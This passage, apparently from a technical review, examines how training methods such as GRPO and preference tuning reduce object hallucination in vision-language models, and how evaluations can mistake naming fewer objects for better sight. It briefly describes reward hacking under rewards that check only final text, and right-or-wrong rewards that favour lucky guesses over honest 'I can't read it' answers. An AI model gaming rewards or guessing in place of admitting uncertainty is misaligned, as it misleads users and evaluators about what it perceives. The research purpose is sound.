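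As with the detector in *HII-DPO*, a real object that DETR misses counts as invented. The reward also does not penalise invented objects outside the 80 types, such as candles, or wrong colours, positions and numbers. LLaVA-1.5 kept its general abilities fairly well, but LLaVA-MORE-8B, a similar model built on a newer language model, lost about two points on ScienceQA and nearly three on AI2D, a diagram-understanding test.

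### Group-based reinforcement learning, step by step

Since 2025, most reinforcement learning for multimodal reasoning has used questions with short answers that a program can check in place of a reward model. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model because it compares several answers to the same question with each other.

Take the photograph of the knife and the plate and ask "How many forks are on the table?" The right answer is 0.

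1. The model writes a group of answers, here 0, 1, 1 and 2.
2. The program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group. *VisPlay* (2025) gives the formula as

   advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

   with a tiny constant added to the divisor so that it is never zero. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.
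4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, within limits.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The limits in step 4 come from the objective, which *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) sets out in full. Let ρ be an answer's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises

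average of min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, training gains nothing more from a right answer once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, or from a wrong one once it is 0.8 times as likely. This prevents a few lucky answers from changing the model too much at once. The last term is the familiar penalty for drifting from the reference model.

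If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it. The sampling test for unused information checks the same condition, so a developer can use it to predict which questions are worth including.

The right-or-wrong reward also encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong benchmarks do. If a model answers "I can't read it" three times about a blurred shop sign and guesses correctly the fourth time, the guess gets an advantage of 1.73 and each honest answer gets −0.58. An intermediate reward for declining to answer, which Kang and colleagues used in their experiments, would reduce the pressure to guess.

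*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) targets hallucinations that are hard to verify and replaces the plain correctness reward with one that takes verifiability into account. Its version of GRPO subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, because the division would cancel any attempt to give some questions more weight than others. For example, if a question's rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are both halved, so dividing one by the other gives the same advantages.

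### Rewards for visual evidence

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model used the image. A model that answers "0 forks" because the question sounds like a trick gets the same reward as one that checked the image. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) attributes visual hallucination and reward hacking to rewards that check only the final text. Several teams have therefore added a separate reward for perceiving the image correctly.

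That paper's method, PEARL, generates a checklist of simpler questions about the evidence each problem depends on. For a geometry problem, one question might be which angle the diagram marks as a right angle. The model answers the checklist separately, and its score serves as a reward. If the model fails the checklist, its reasoning on the main problem gets no update, so a lucky answer based on a misread diagram isn't reinforced.

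*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) uses a "blindfolded reasoner". The model describes the visual facts relevant to a question, and a second system tries to answer the question from that description alone. If the second system answers correctly, the model gets a perception reward of 1, and otherwise 0. This separates perception errors from reasoning errors without human labels for the visual facts. But the second system can guess correctly from an incomplete description, and an invented detail doesn't lower the reward if the answer doesn't depend on it.

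*Seeing with You* (2026) trains one model in two roles, each with its own reward. As the observer, the model writes a caption of the evidence needed for the question, and as the solver, it answers from that caption. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on eight benchmarks, all of which have short, verifiable answers. The paper acknowledges that rewards are harder to define for open-ended writing and that a short caption loses some of what is in a picture. These methods are therefore least suited to long descriptions, where most invented objects appear.

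A model can also read the evidence in an image correctly but drop, distort or contradict it later in its reasoning. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) calls this the "perception-reasoning disconnect". In the paper's comparison of training methods, the accuracy of final answers seemed to depend more on faithful use of the evidence than on faithful perception. This supports the alignment account, at least for reasoning problems. The paper's own method trains attention to the image for both perception and use of the evidence.

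### Does longer reasoning weaken sight?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These models can hallucinate more, even though they have more opportunity to check the picture. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested eight open reasoning models with three or seven billion parameters. All of them did worse on five perception tests than Qwen2.5-VL, the model their developers had started from.

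The reasoning models gave less attention to the image and more to the user's instructions, and the shift grew as the reasoning got longer. Part of such a shift occurs because attention weights add up to 1, so adding text tokens dilutes the image's share. If a model spread its attention evenly, 576 image tokens would get 85% of it alongside 100 text tokens, but only 49% alongside 600. Dilution can't explain why attention to the instructions rose. It is also unclear how much the change in attention contributed to the errors, since a model can attend to the right part of an image and still misread it.

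The team then varied the length of the reasoning directly. In one method, they averaged the model's internal vectors separately over long and short chains of reasoning, then added a multiple of the difference while the model was writing. Accuracy usually rose with length at first and then fell. It was highest on perception questions with short or moderate reasoning, while mathematical questions benefited from more. Removing the reasoning made the models worse at both. The results favour matching the length of reasoning to the task over making it as short as possible.

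The type of training seems to matter too. In the reported results for seven-billion-parameter models, the four trained with reinforcement learning alone got, on average, 62% of perception questions and 53% of reasoning questions right. The two that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning averaged 57% and 47%, and wrote about 175 tokens per perception question, compared with 120 for the other four. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a rigid style of reasoning. But the models also differed in their training data, and among the three-billion-parameter models, the one that began with fine-tuning scored between the other two on perception.

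Their combined measure of reasoning and perception, RH-AUC, plots the two accuracies against each other at different reasoning lengths, rescales both to run from 0 to 1, and takes the area under the curve. OpenVLThinker scores 0.54 and ThinkLite 0.52, although ThinkLite is more accurate on both kinds of question. The measure apparently reflects how accuracy changes with reasoning length more than how high the accuracy is.

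*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically studied how hallucination affects reinforcement post-training. All eight models come from Qwen2.5-VL, and the team did not retrain any of them under controlled conditions.

### Preference tuning on the reasoning itself

If errors enter during the reasoning, correcting only the final answer may come too late. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked several reasoning models to describe MSCOCO images and checked the reasoning and the final description separately. The description usually contained an invented object when the reasoning did, and almost never when the reasoning had none. They treat this as evidence that errors in the reasoning cause errors in the answer, though some of the correlation could come from difficult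 images that produce errors in both.

The C3PO method first shortens the model's reasoning. A separate scoring model rates the importance of each token in reasoning chains that the original model wrote, and C3PO removes the lowest-rated 10%. The original model is then fine-tuned on the shortened chains and its own unchanged answers. This reduced hallucination somewhat, even though it added no new information about the images.

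Preference tuning follows. Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, reads the image, the question and the correct answer, and corrects the reasoning sentence by sentence. The corrected chain z⁺ is preferred over each of three rejected ones:

- the model's original chain
- a chain that the model writes with 30% of the image masked
- a chain that it writes when told to follow its expectations and partly ignore the image

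With R for β times the log ratio against the reference model, the main losses for each rejected chain z⁻ and its answer y⁻ are

reasoning loss = −ln σ(R(z⁺) − R(z⁻))

full-output loss = −ln σ(R(z⁺, y⁺) − R(z⁻, y⁻))

The method also anchors the preferred reasoning and answer, as mDPO does. Fang and colleagues trained five seven-billion-parameter reasoning models on data built from 20,000 RLAIF-V examples and compared C3PO with versions of RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO that they had adapted to these models. The table gives the percentage of 300 descriptions with an invented object:

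| Model | Before | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.0 |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 41.7 | 35.3 |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 40.0 |
| MM-R1 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| ThinkLite | 41.7 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 38.0 |

RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO more than halved LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER, but they barely helped here and sometimes made things worse. C3PO improved all five models, but only by 1.7 to 5.4 points, or 5 to 16 descriptions out of 300. The tuned models wrote longer descriptions on a separate test, so the gain doesn't seem to come from saying less. On AMBER's yes/no questions, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

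The ablation gives limited support for focusing on reasoning. For Orsta-R1, removing the reasoning loss raised the rate from 35.3% to 37.3%, a difference of six descriptions. Removing the loss on the full output, ordinary DPO on the reasoning and answer together, raised it to 39.7%.

### What developers of open models use

At least one openly available general model, OmniLMM-12B, was trained with preference tuning. Yu and colleagues built it by applying their corrections and weighted loss to stronger base models. They report that 4.5% of its object mentions on Object HalBench are wrong, a lower rate than for GPT-4V or their tuned version of Muffin.

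Liu, Xu and colleagues describe GRPO as the standard method for training open reasoning models. Researchers usually use it to improve reasoning. MM-R1, for example, was trained on 6,000 mathematical problems and MM-Eureka on 15,000 reasoning examples, with no separate perception data listed for either. Adding perception data did not reliably improve RH-AUC. Ocean-R1, which was trained on reasoning first and perception second, had the best score of the group at 0.63, but R1-Onevision used 80,000 perception examples and had one of the lowest, at 0.46.

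## Judging whether the tuned model is better

A tuned model can lower its hallucination rate simply by naming fewer objects, without seeing any better.

A change of prompt can have the same effect without any training. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a version of InstructBLIP to "Describe the image." It wrote 81 words on average, and 8.5% of the objects it mentioned were wrong. With the prompt "Provide a description of the image." it wrote 11 words on average, and 3.1% of the objects it mentioned were wrong.

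Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, call this pattern risk suppression. They tested six decoding-time methods on three seven-billion-parameter models. On LLaVA-NeXT, the methods that hallucinated less also tended to cover fewer objects, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. Reducing hallucination did not reliably improve scores on MMStar, a test of perception and reasoning that leaves out questions a model can answer from text alone. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and method improved fine-grained perception by more than one point. However, each correlation is based on a handful of methods, and the study did not include preference tuning.

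### Four tuned models that name fewer objects

Lee asked the same question about preference tuning, using four publicly released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B: RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO. Each model described 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail.

| | Wrong mentions (CHAIRi, %) | Distinct objects that are wrong (%) | Object coverage (%) | F1 | Words | Distinct objects named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
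| Untuned | 14.4 | 26.4 | 80.5 | 76.9 | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 7.4 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 7.3 | 65.1 | 76.5 | 77.6 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 11.4 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 21.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 83.5 | 2.8 |

The second column counts each type of object once per description. This matters because models repeat themselves. If a description mentions a plate five times and an invented fork once, only one of the six mentions is wrong, but one of the two types of object is invented.

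F1 combines coverage with the share of distinct objects that are correct. For RLAIF-V it is 2 × 92.6 × 68.4 ÷ (92.6 + 68.4) = 78.7. By this measure, none of the four tuned models is clearly better than the untuned one. RLAIF-V scored 1.8 points higher than the untuned model, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.0. On a second sample of 500 photographs, CSR scored 2.0 points lower than the untuned model.

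F1 gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives, which may not suit every use. It also can't show whether the tuned model balances these errors better than the untuned model could have.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

Lee's control makes the untuned model stop earlier until it covers as few objects as the tuned one. A language model ends its answer by producing a special end token. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, adding a bias b to the end token's score makes the model stop as soon as

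ln p(end) + b ≥ ln p(most likely other token)

Suppose that after two sentences the end token has a probability of 3% and the likeliest next word has 60%. The untuned model keeps writing. Since ln(0.60 ÷ 0.03) is 3.0, a bias of 3 on the end token would make it stop there. The bias changes nothing before that point, so the result is the untuned model's description cut off after two sentences. One set of the untuned model's descriptions is therefore enough to work out the result for every positive bias.

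With H as the hallucination rate, here CHAIRi, the comparison uses three quantities:

raw gain = H(untuned) − H(tuned)

stopping-controlled gain = H(untuned, stopped at the tuned model's coverage) − H(tuned)

stopping share = 1 − stopping-controlled gain ÷ raw gain

For RLAIF-V, the raw gain is 14.39 − 3.39 = 11.00 points. When the untuned model stops early enough to cover about 68% of the objects, its rate falls to 7.65. The stopping-controlled gain is 7.65 − 3.39 = 4.26 points, and the stopping share is 1 − 4.26 ÷ 11.00, or 61%. Lee chose the bias on one half of the images and compared the models on the other half, to avoid fitting the bias to chance features of the test photographs.

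| | Raw gain | Gain at equal coverage (95% interval) | Stopping share | Share on the second sample | Share on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.0 | 4.3 (2.6 to 6.1) | 61% | 58% | 20% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.5 | 2.4 (1.0 to 4.1) | 77% | 61% | 64% |
| CSR | 8.9 | 1.3 (0.0 to 2.8) | 86% | 74% | 103% |
| HA-DPO | 2.3 | −1.5 (−4.4 to 1.3) | Too uncertain | 74% | 115% |

On the two MSCOCO samples, stopping early reproduced 58–86% of the gain for the first three models. HA-DPO had no measurable gain left at equal coverage. Comparing methods at equal coverage can also change their ranking. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO had nearly the same raw gain, but RLAIF-V kept significantly more of it.

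RLAIF-V does much better on AMBER because its coverage there fell by only 1.8 points. It left out few additional objects, so early stopping explains little of its gain. The stopping share therefore depends on the model and the benchmark and isn't a fixed property of a training method.

A developer can also use training to change when the model stops writing. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argue in *Less is More* that LLaVA's training descriptions contain more detail than the model can perceive, so it learns to keep writing after it has described everything it can perceive. The model was more likely to stop when they added noise to the image and less likely when they placed a second picture beside it, which suggests that it compares what it has written with what it can perceive.

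Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the end token's probability wherever the training text continues. Yue and colleagues leave the end token out of the calculation at those positions, so training no longer discourages the model from stopping. One pass of this training on LLaVA's existing instruction data, with no preference pairs, cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with an invented object from 50.0% to 36.8%. Coverage fell from 77.1% to 74.3%. Truncating the descriptions or penalising length removed fewer hallucinations or lost more coverage. Any preference-tuning method should be able to beat this baseline, which needs far fewer resources.

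### Why matching length is not enough

Longer descriptions usually contain more hallucinations, so several teams have compared models at equal description length. *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* introduced LeHaCE, which fits a curve of hallucination against length and compares models at the same point on it. It also reports the curve's slope, which measures how quickly hallucination increases as a model's descriptions get longer.

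When Lee used the end-token bias to match word count instead of coverage, early stopping reproduced only 0–24% of the gains, which made almost all of the improvement appear real. But matching word count doesn't match coverage, because at equal coverage the tuned models' descriptions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the untuned model's. RLAIF-V, for example, uses slightly more words than the untuned model but names a third fewer distinct objects. Matching its length doesn't require shortening the untuned model's descriptions, so the difference in coverage remains.

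*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) offers a possible reason why word counts are a poor control. It attributes the extra risk to the model's growing reliance on the text it has already written to keep a long answer coherent and complete, rather than to length itself. If so, two 90-word descriptions can carry very different risks, depending on how many new claims they make.

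*HallE-Control* (2023) came closer to the right control. One of the models it compared seemed to hallucinate very little but named only 0.8 objects per sentence. The paper therefore balanced the models' descriptions at about 100 words and nine objects, and found that all the models then did similarly badly. This still does not ensure that the models cover equally many distinct objects, because a model can reach nine mentions by naming three objects three times each.

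### What happened to the missing objects

If the tuned models missed objects only because they stopped too soon, making them write more would lead them to mention those objects. Lee tested this by lowering the end token's logit by up to 10, which makes its odds up to 22,000 times lower. At settings where fewer than 5% of the descriptions reached the 512-token limit, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2%, 9% and 4% of their lost coverage. Between 94% and 96% of the added mentions repeated objects that the description had already named. For example, RLAIF-V described the people and the cake in one image, then added a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake.

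Early stopping therefore reproduces much of the gain, but these models achieve it by mentioning fewer kinds of object rather than by stopping early.

The untuned model's description of the same photograph names about half of the objects that each of the three tuned models misses. Lee used this to restore some of them. A program listed the objects that only the untuned model had named and kept those to which it had given a high enough probability. It then added a sentence for each, such as "There is also a handbag in the image." Lee set the probability threshold on the first sample of photographs and applied it to the second, with these results:

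| | Coverage (%) | Distinct objects that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 80.1 | 26.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 66.4 → 79.2 | 8.4 → 21.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6 → 79.5 | 7.6 → 25.0 |
| CSR | 64.7 → 79.7 | 12.2 → 25.8 |

Coverage returned almost to its original level, but most of the hallucination came back too. Only 41–45% of the added objects were in the pictures. Only RLAIF-V with restored objects was still measurably better than the untuned model stopped at the same coverage.

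A stricter threshold gave a more useful compromise. It brought RLAIF-V's coverage to 72.3% with 12.1% of distinct objects wrong, compared with 17.5% for the untuned model at the same coverage. A better version would check each candidate against the photograph before adding it, for example with a neutral yes/no question.

### How much the remaining gain proves

A gain at equal coverage could still come from learning which words are often wrong, regardless of the image. Lee therefore ran the test described earlier for POVID, which measures how tuning changes the log-probability of real and invented objects in the untuned model's descriptions. RLAIF-V lowered it by 2.7 for real objects and 6.9 for invented ones. This gap of 4.2 shrank to 0.85 when Lee replaced the image with an unrelated photograph, so most of it depended on the image.

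For the other three models, the gap was at most 0.5 and no larger with the right photograph than with the wrong one. CHAIR-DPO hallucinates less than the untuned model at equal coverage, but this test provides no evidence that it learned to make better use of the image.

The study is limited to one small model from 2023, one prompt and greedy decoding. It measures only whether the objects mentioned are present, so correcting colours or positions would not improve a method's score. Both MSCOCO samples come from the same collection, although AMBER provides a partial check.

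The control may be too weak. When Lee asked the untuned model to describe each picture briefly, it covered 79.0% of the objects with a CHAIRi of 11.5, compared with 13.2 for early stopping at the same coverage. This difference, on MSCOCO, could be due to chance, but a smaller difference on AMBER was statistically significant. A better way of making the untuned model cautious might therefore reproduce more of the gain. Finally, the stopping share compares outcomes, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain arose because tuning made the model say less.

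### One training run from data to verdict

In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad describe a small tuning run in enough detail to show how a developer might judge one. They began with 8,386 preference pairs that the HSA-DPO team had released. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini to check each pair against its image, and a pair passed if either model approved it. They then used LLaVA-1.5-7B to try to repair the preferred answers in the pairs that failed, and GPT-4.1-mini to check the repairs.

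The team ran the checks with two prompts:

| Prompt | Accepted at once | Rejected | Repaired and approved | Pairs for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 7,818 | 568 | 244 | 8,062 |
| Instructions and two worked examples | 7,132 | 1,254 | 746 | 7,874 |

Adding two short text examples to the judges' prompt raised the share of pairs they rejected from 7% to 15%. No human audit shows which set of verdicts was better. The prompt also told the judges not to reject an answer only because it was shorter. That is reasonable for removing false details, but it gives less protection against answers that omit true ones. In one of the two examples, the approved answer changes "a red umbrella" to "an umbrella".

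The team then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one epoch with LoRA adapters of rank 128, a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 32. Ordinary DPO and HSA-DPO used all the original pairs. The two judged datasets used a loss with a margin for severity:

loss = −ln σ(β × [Δ − 0.5 × S ÷ 3])

Δ is the usual difference between the two log ratios, and S is the severity of the rejected answer's errors, from 0 to 3. With β at 0.1, the severity term changes the number inside σ by at most 0.05. At the start of training, this makes an update at most 2.5% larger than under DPO, so the term is very unlikely to have made much difference.

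| | Untuned | DPO | HSA-DPO | Judged pairs | Judged pairs, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object (%) | 53.0 | 37.7 | 38.0 | 36.0 | 40.3 |
| Object HalBench: wrong object mentions (%) | 15.7 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| AMBER: wrong objects (CHAIR, %) | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| AMBER: answers with a hallucination (%) | 35.9 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 26.9 |
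| AMBER: object coverage (%) | 51.7 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| POPE, adversarial: precision (%) | 89.9 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 90.3 | – |
| POPE, adversarial: recall (%) | 79.1 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 78.3 | – |
| POPE, adversarial: F1 | 84.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 83.9 | – |

The percentages in the first row all correspond to whole numbers out of 300 descriptions. Tuning eliminated invented objects in 38 to 51 of them, which is too many to be explained by chance in the choice of photographs. But the results don't justify paying for the judges, because the best tuned model beat ordinary DPO by only five descriptions and did no better on AMBER. The team also trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary with a different random seed. The versions also differ in data, loss and number of updates at the same time.

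Coverage fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points. The team did not run the stopping control, but Lee's AMBER results allow a rough estimate because both studies used the same untuned model and measured nearly the same coverage for it. In Lee's study, stopping early enough to lose 1.8 points of coverage lowered AMBER's CHAIR by about 0.9 points. Ordinary DPO in this run lost the same coverage and lowered CHAIR by 2.5 points. Early stopping might explain about a third of the gain.

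The tuned model did not improve on POPE. Its precision rose, its recall fell, and its F1 dropped by 0.3 points, which is too small a difference to interpret. Tuning on these pairs seems to have made long descriptions more accurate and slightly reduced their coverage, without making the model better at saying whether an object is present.

### Answering "no" more often

On yes/no questions, the equivalent of naming fewer objects is answering "no" more often. Half of POPE's questions have "yes" as the right answer, so a reader can work out how often a model said "yes" even if a paper doesn't report it:

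share of "yes" answers = recall ÷ (2 × precision)

In the run above, this share fell from 44.0% to 43.1% under ordinary DPO.

*HallusionBench* (2023) measures bias as the share of questions that a model answers with "yes" minus the share for which "yes" is correct. In Lee's tests on POPE's random questions, the bias was −9.4 points for untuned LLaVA and −16.5 for RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%. Lee then shifted the untuned model's threshold for answering "yes" until it answered "yes" as often as each tuned model. With the shifted threshold, the untuned model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of each tuned model's, and it gave the same answer as the tuned model to 94–99% of the questions. For these four models, tuning had changed little on POPE except the threshold.

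A change in how often a model says "yes" can also make a method look good. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, studied visual contrastive decoding (VCD) on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On POPE's random questions about MSCOCO photographs, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about another collection, where the model already said "yes" too often, VCD raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Telling the model to answer "yes" if possible produced gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

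Yin and colleagues also found an unfair baseline in papers that compared contrastive methods with ordinary sampling. If a model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2%, greedy decoding always gets the question right, while ordinary sampling gets it wrong 8.8% of the time. Contrastive methods include a rule that discards unlikely tokens, which brings sampling close to greedy decoding. That rule accounted for nearly all of the reported gain. Comparisons of tuned and untuned models should therefore use the same decoding settings for both.

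Rewording the questions can also expose bias. Yan and colleagues negated POPE's questions, which reversed the correct answers, and tested 20 versions of nine open models. Scores on the original and negated questions had a correlation of only 0.36, although repeating the original test gave almost identical results. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and it answered "yes" to only 2.1% of the negated questions. Some of these failures may reflect trouble with negation rather than a fixed preference for one answer. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) also scores questions in pairs, which penalises a model that gives the same answer by default.

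### Judges, photographs and baselines

Open-ended answers avoid the yes/no problem, but scoring them usually requires a language model as judge. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable on MMHal-Bench, so they had people count the hallucinations. Yan and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.75 between that benchmark's automatic scores and human judgments. They got 0.96 on their own benchmark by giving the judge a simpler task, in which it first checks whether the main answer matches a reference answer and then counts any additional false claims.

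*PVFH-Bench* (2026) shows how to check an automatic judge. People graded 200 answers, 50 from each of four tasks, without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with the judge 95.5% of the time overall and at least 92% on every task.

When errors are rare, a judge can agree with people on most answers and still miss many of the errors. If 10% of a tuned model's answers contain a hallucination, a judge that misses 45% of those answers but makes no other mistakes still agrees with people 95.5% of the time. An audit should therefore report the share of errors the judge misses, separately from agreement, for both the tuned and the untuned model. If the judge misses a larger share of errors in one model, the comparison is biased.

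The choice of test images also matters, because LLaVA's instruction data describe MSCOCO images, and CHAIR and POPE usually draw their test images from the same collection. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) selected test images that did not overlap with its training images, so the model could not be tested on memorised pictures. But a model can still benefit from familiar kinds of scene and the same 80 types of object. *THRONE* (2024) therefore adds a test on Objects365, a collection that developers rarely use for training. Incorrect labels are another weakness. Yan and colleagues judged 16% of the POPE items they checked to be invalid, mostly because of errors in MSCOCO's annotations.

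Scores from different papers often can't be compared. *Beyond Seeing* and *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* both test untuned LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench, and they report similar shares of descriptions that contain an invented object, 53.0% and 54.7%. But the shares of mentions that are wrong differ widely, at 15.7% and 26.5%. One team may have counted every mention, while the other counted each object once. In Lee's data, that choice alone changes the rate from 14.4% to 26.4%.

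The choice of photographs also has a large effect on the measured hallucination rate. Lee found invented objects in 47.2% of the untuned model's descriptions on one set of 500 images and 55.2% on the other. A tuned model tested on the first set would look eight points better than an untuned one tested on the second, even if tuning had done nothing.

Papers sometimes disagree even on whether tuning raised or lowered a score. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* lists RLAIF-V's POPE accuracy about three points above untuned LLaVA-1.5's, while Lee measured it 3.4 to 5.6 points below. Such disagreements make retests of released models valuable. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024) retested HA-DPO and POVID and found no significant improvement in POPE F1.

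### The case for the tuned models

Part of the gain from preference tuning remains in the strictest available comparison, which compares models at equal coverage. There, 14.8% of RLAIF-V's descriptions contain an invented object, compared with 22.4% of the untuned model's. For CHAIR-DPO, the figures are 14.0% tuned and 18.6% untuned. CSR shows no gain, at 21.0% tuned and 20.0% untuned.

Tuning does not always reduce coverage. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, the OPPO method cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER from 40.4% to 14.9% while coverage rose from 50.1% to 59.3%, so naming fewer objects can't explain the drop. HALVA and mDPO also reduced hallucination on LLaVA-1.5-7B without losing coverage. The trade-off between hallucination and coverage is common but seems to depend on the training data and the loss.

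For some uses, a shorter correct answer is also what people want. Yue and colleagues call their small loss of coverage a "beneficial compromise" because the model guesses less about things it can't see well. Lee's averages suggest that RLAIF-V names about 0.7 fewer invented objects per description than the untuned model, and about 0.3 fewer real ones. That is a good trade if a false object does more than half as much harm as a true one does good. This is probably the case for a blind user, who can't check the picture, but it may not be for a search index, where a missing object makes a photograph impossible to find.

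This argument justifies a cautious model, but it doesn't show that the model interprets images more accurately. A developer who only wants caution should first try shortening the prompt or stopping generation earlier.

### What to report

Some papers already report the most important figures. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026), on a decoding-time method, gives description length and coverage alongside CHAIR and finds both close to the original model's. A fuller report would include the following:

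| What to report | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Coverage, length and number of distinct objects beside every hallucination rate | Hallucination and coverage fall together, or length holds steady while the number of distinct objects drops |
| The untuned model stopped early at the tuned model's coverage | Most of the gain disappears |
| Log-probabilities of real and invented objects, with the right photograph and an unrelated one | The model separates them just as well with the wrong photograph |
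| Precision, recall and the share of "yes" answers on POPE | Precision rises and recall falls, or a shifted threshold gives the untuned model the same accuracy |
| Results for a second wording of each prompt | The length of the descriptions or the ranking of the models changes |
| A blind human check of the judge, with missed errors counted for each model | The judge misses more errors in one model than in the other |
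| Results on photographs from outside the training collection | The gain is much smaller there |
| The untuned model's score in the same set-up, beside its published score | The two differ by as much as the claimed gain |
| Intervals over images, and several training runs with different seeds | Versions of the method differ by less than repeated runs do |
| A general test such as MMStar, and a test of reading text in images | Accuracy falls on tasks that the training pairs did not cover |
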